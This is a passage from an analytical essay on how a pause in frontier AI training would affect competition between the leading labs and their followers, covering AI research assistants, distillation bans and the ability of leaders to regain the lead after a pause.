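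The tools also still need skilled people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still save a researcher a lot of time, so this doesn't contradict METR. But it suggests that the labs' advantage still depends heavily on researchers, whom a rich competitor can hire.

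A pause would probably narrow the gap in tools between the top labs and their followers. Once the labs had released their finished models, a follower could use the same AI assistants as the labs, unless they refused to sell to it. A lab that had stopped training would also have more reason to enforce its ban on distillation. OpenAI would find it hard to cut off Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's models.

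The paused labs might also keep using AI to find better methods in small experiments, much as Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its current delay. A lab that did this for two years could resume with many tested ideas, so a follower that took the lead during the pause might lose it soon after the pause ended.

If one of the four companies overtook the top labs, it would have the world's best AI research assistant and could keep it for its own staff. If such assistants really double the speed of research, that could make up for some of the help the company lost by no longer having a leader to follow.
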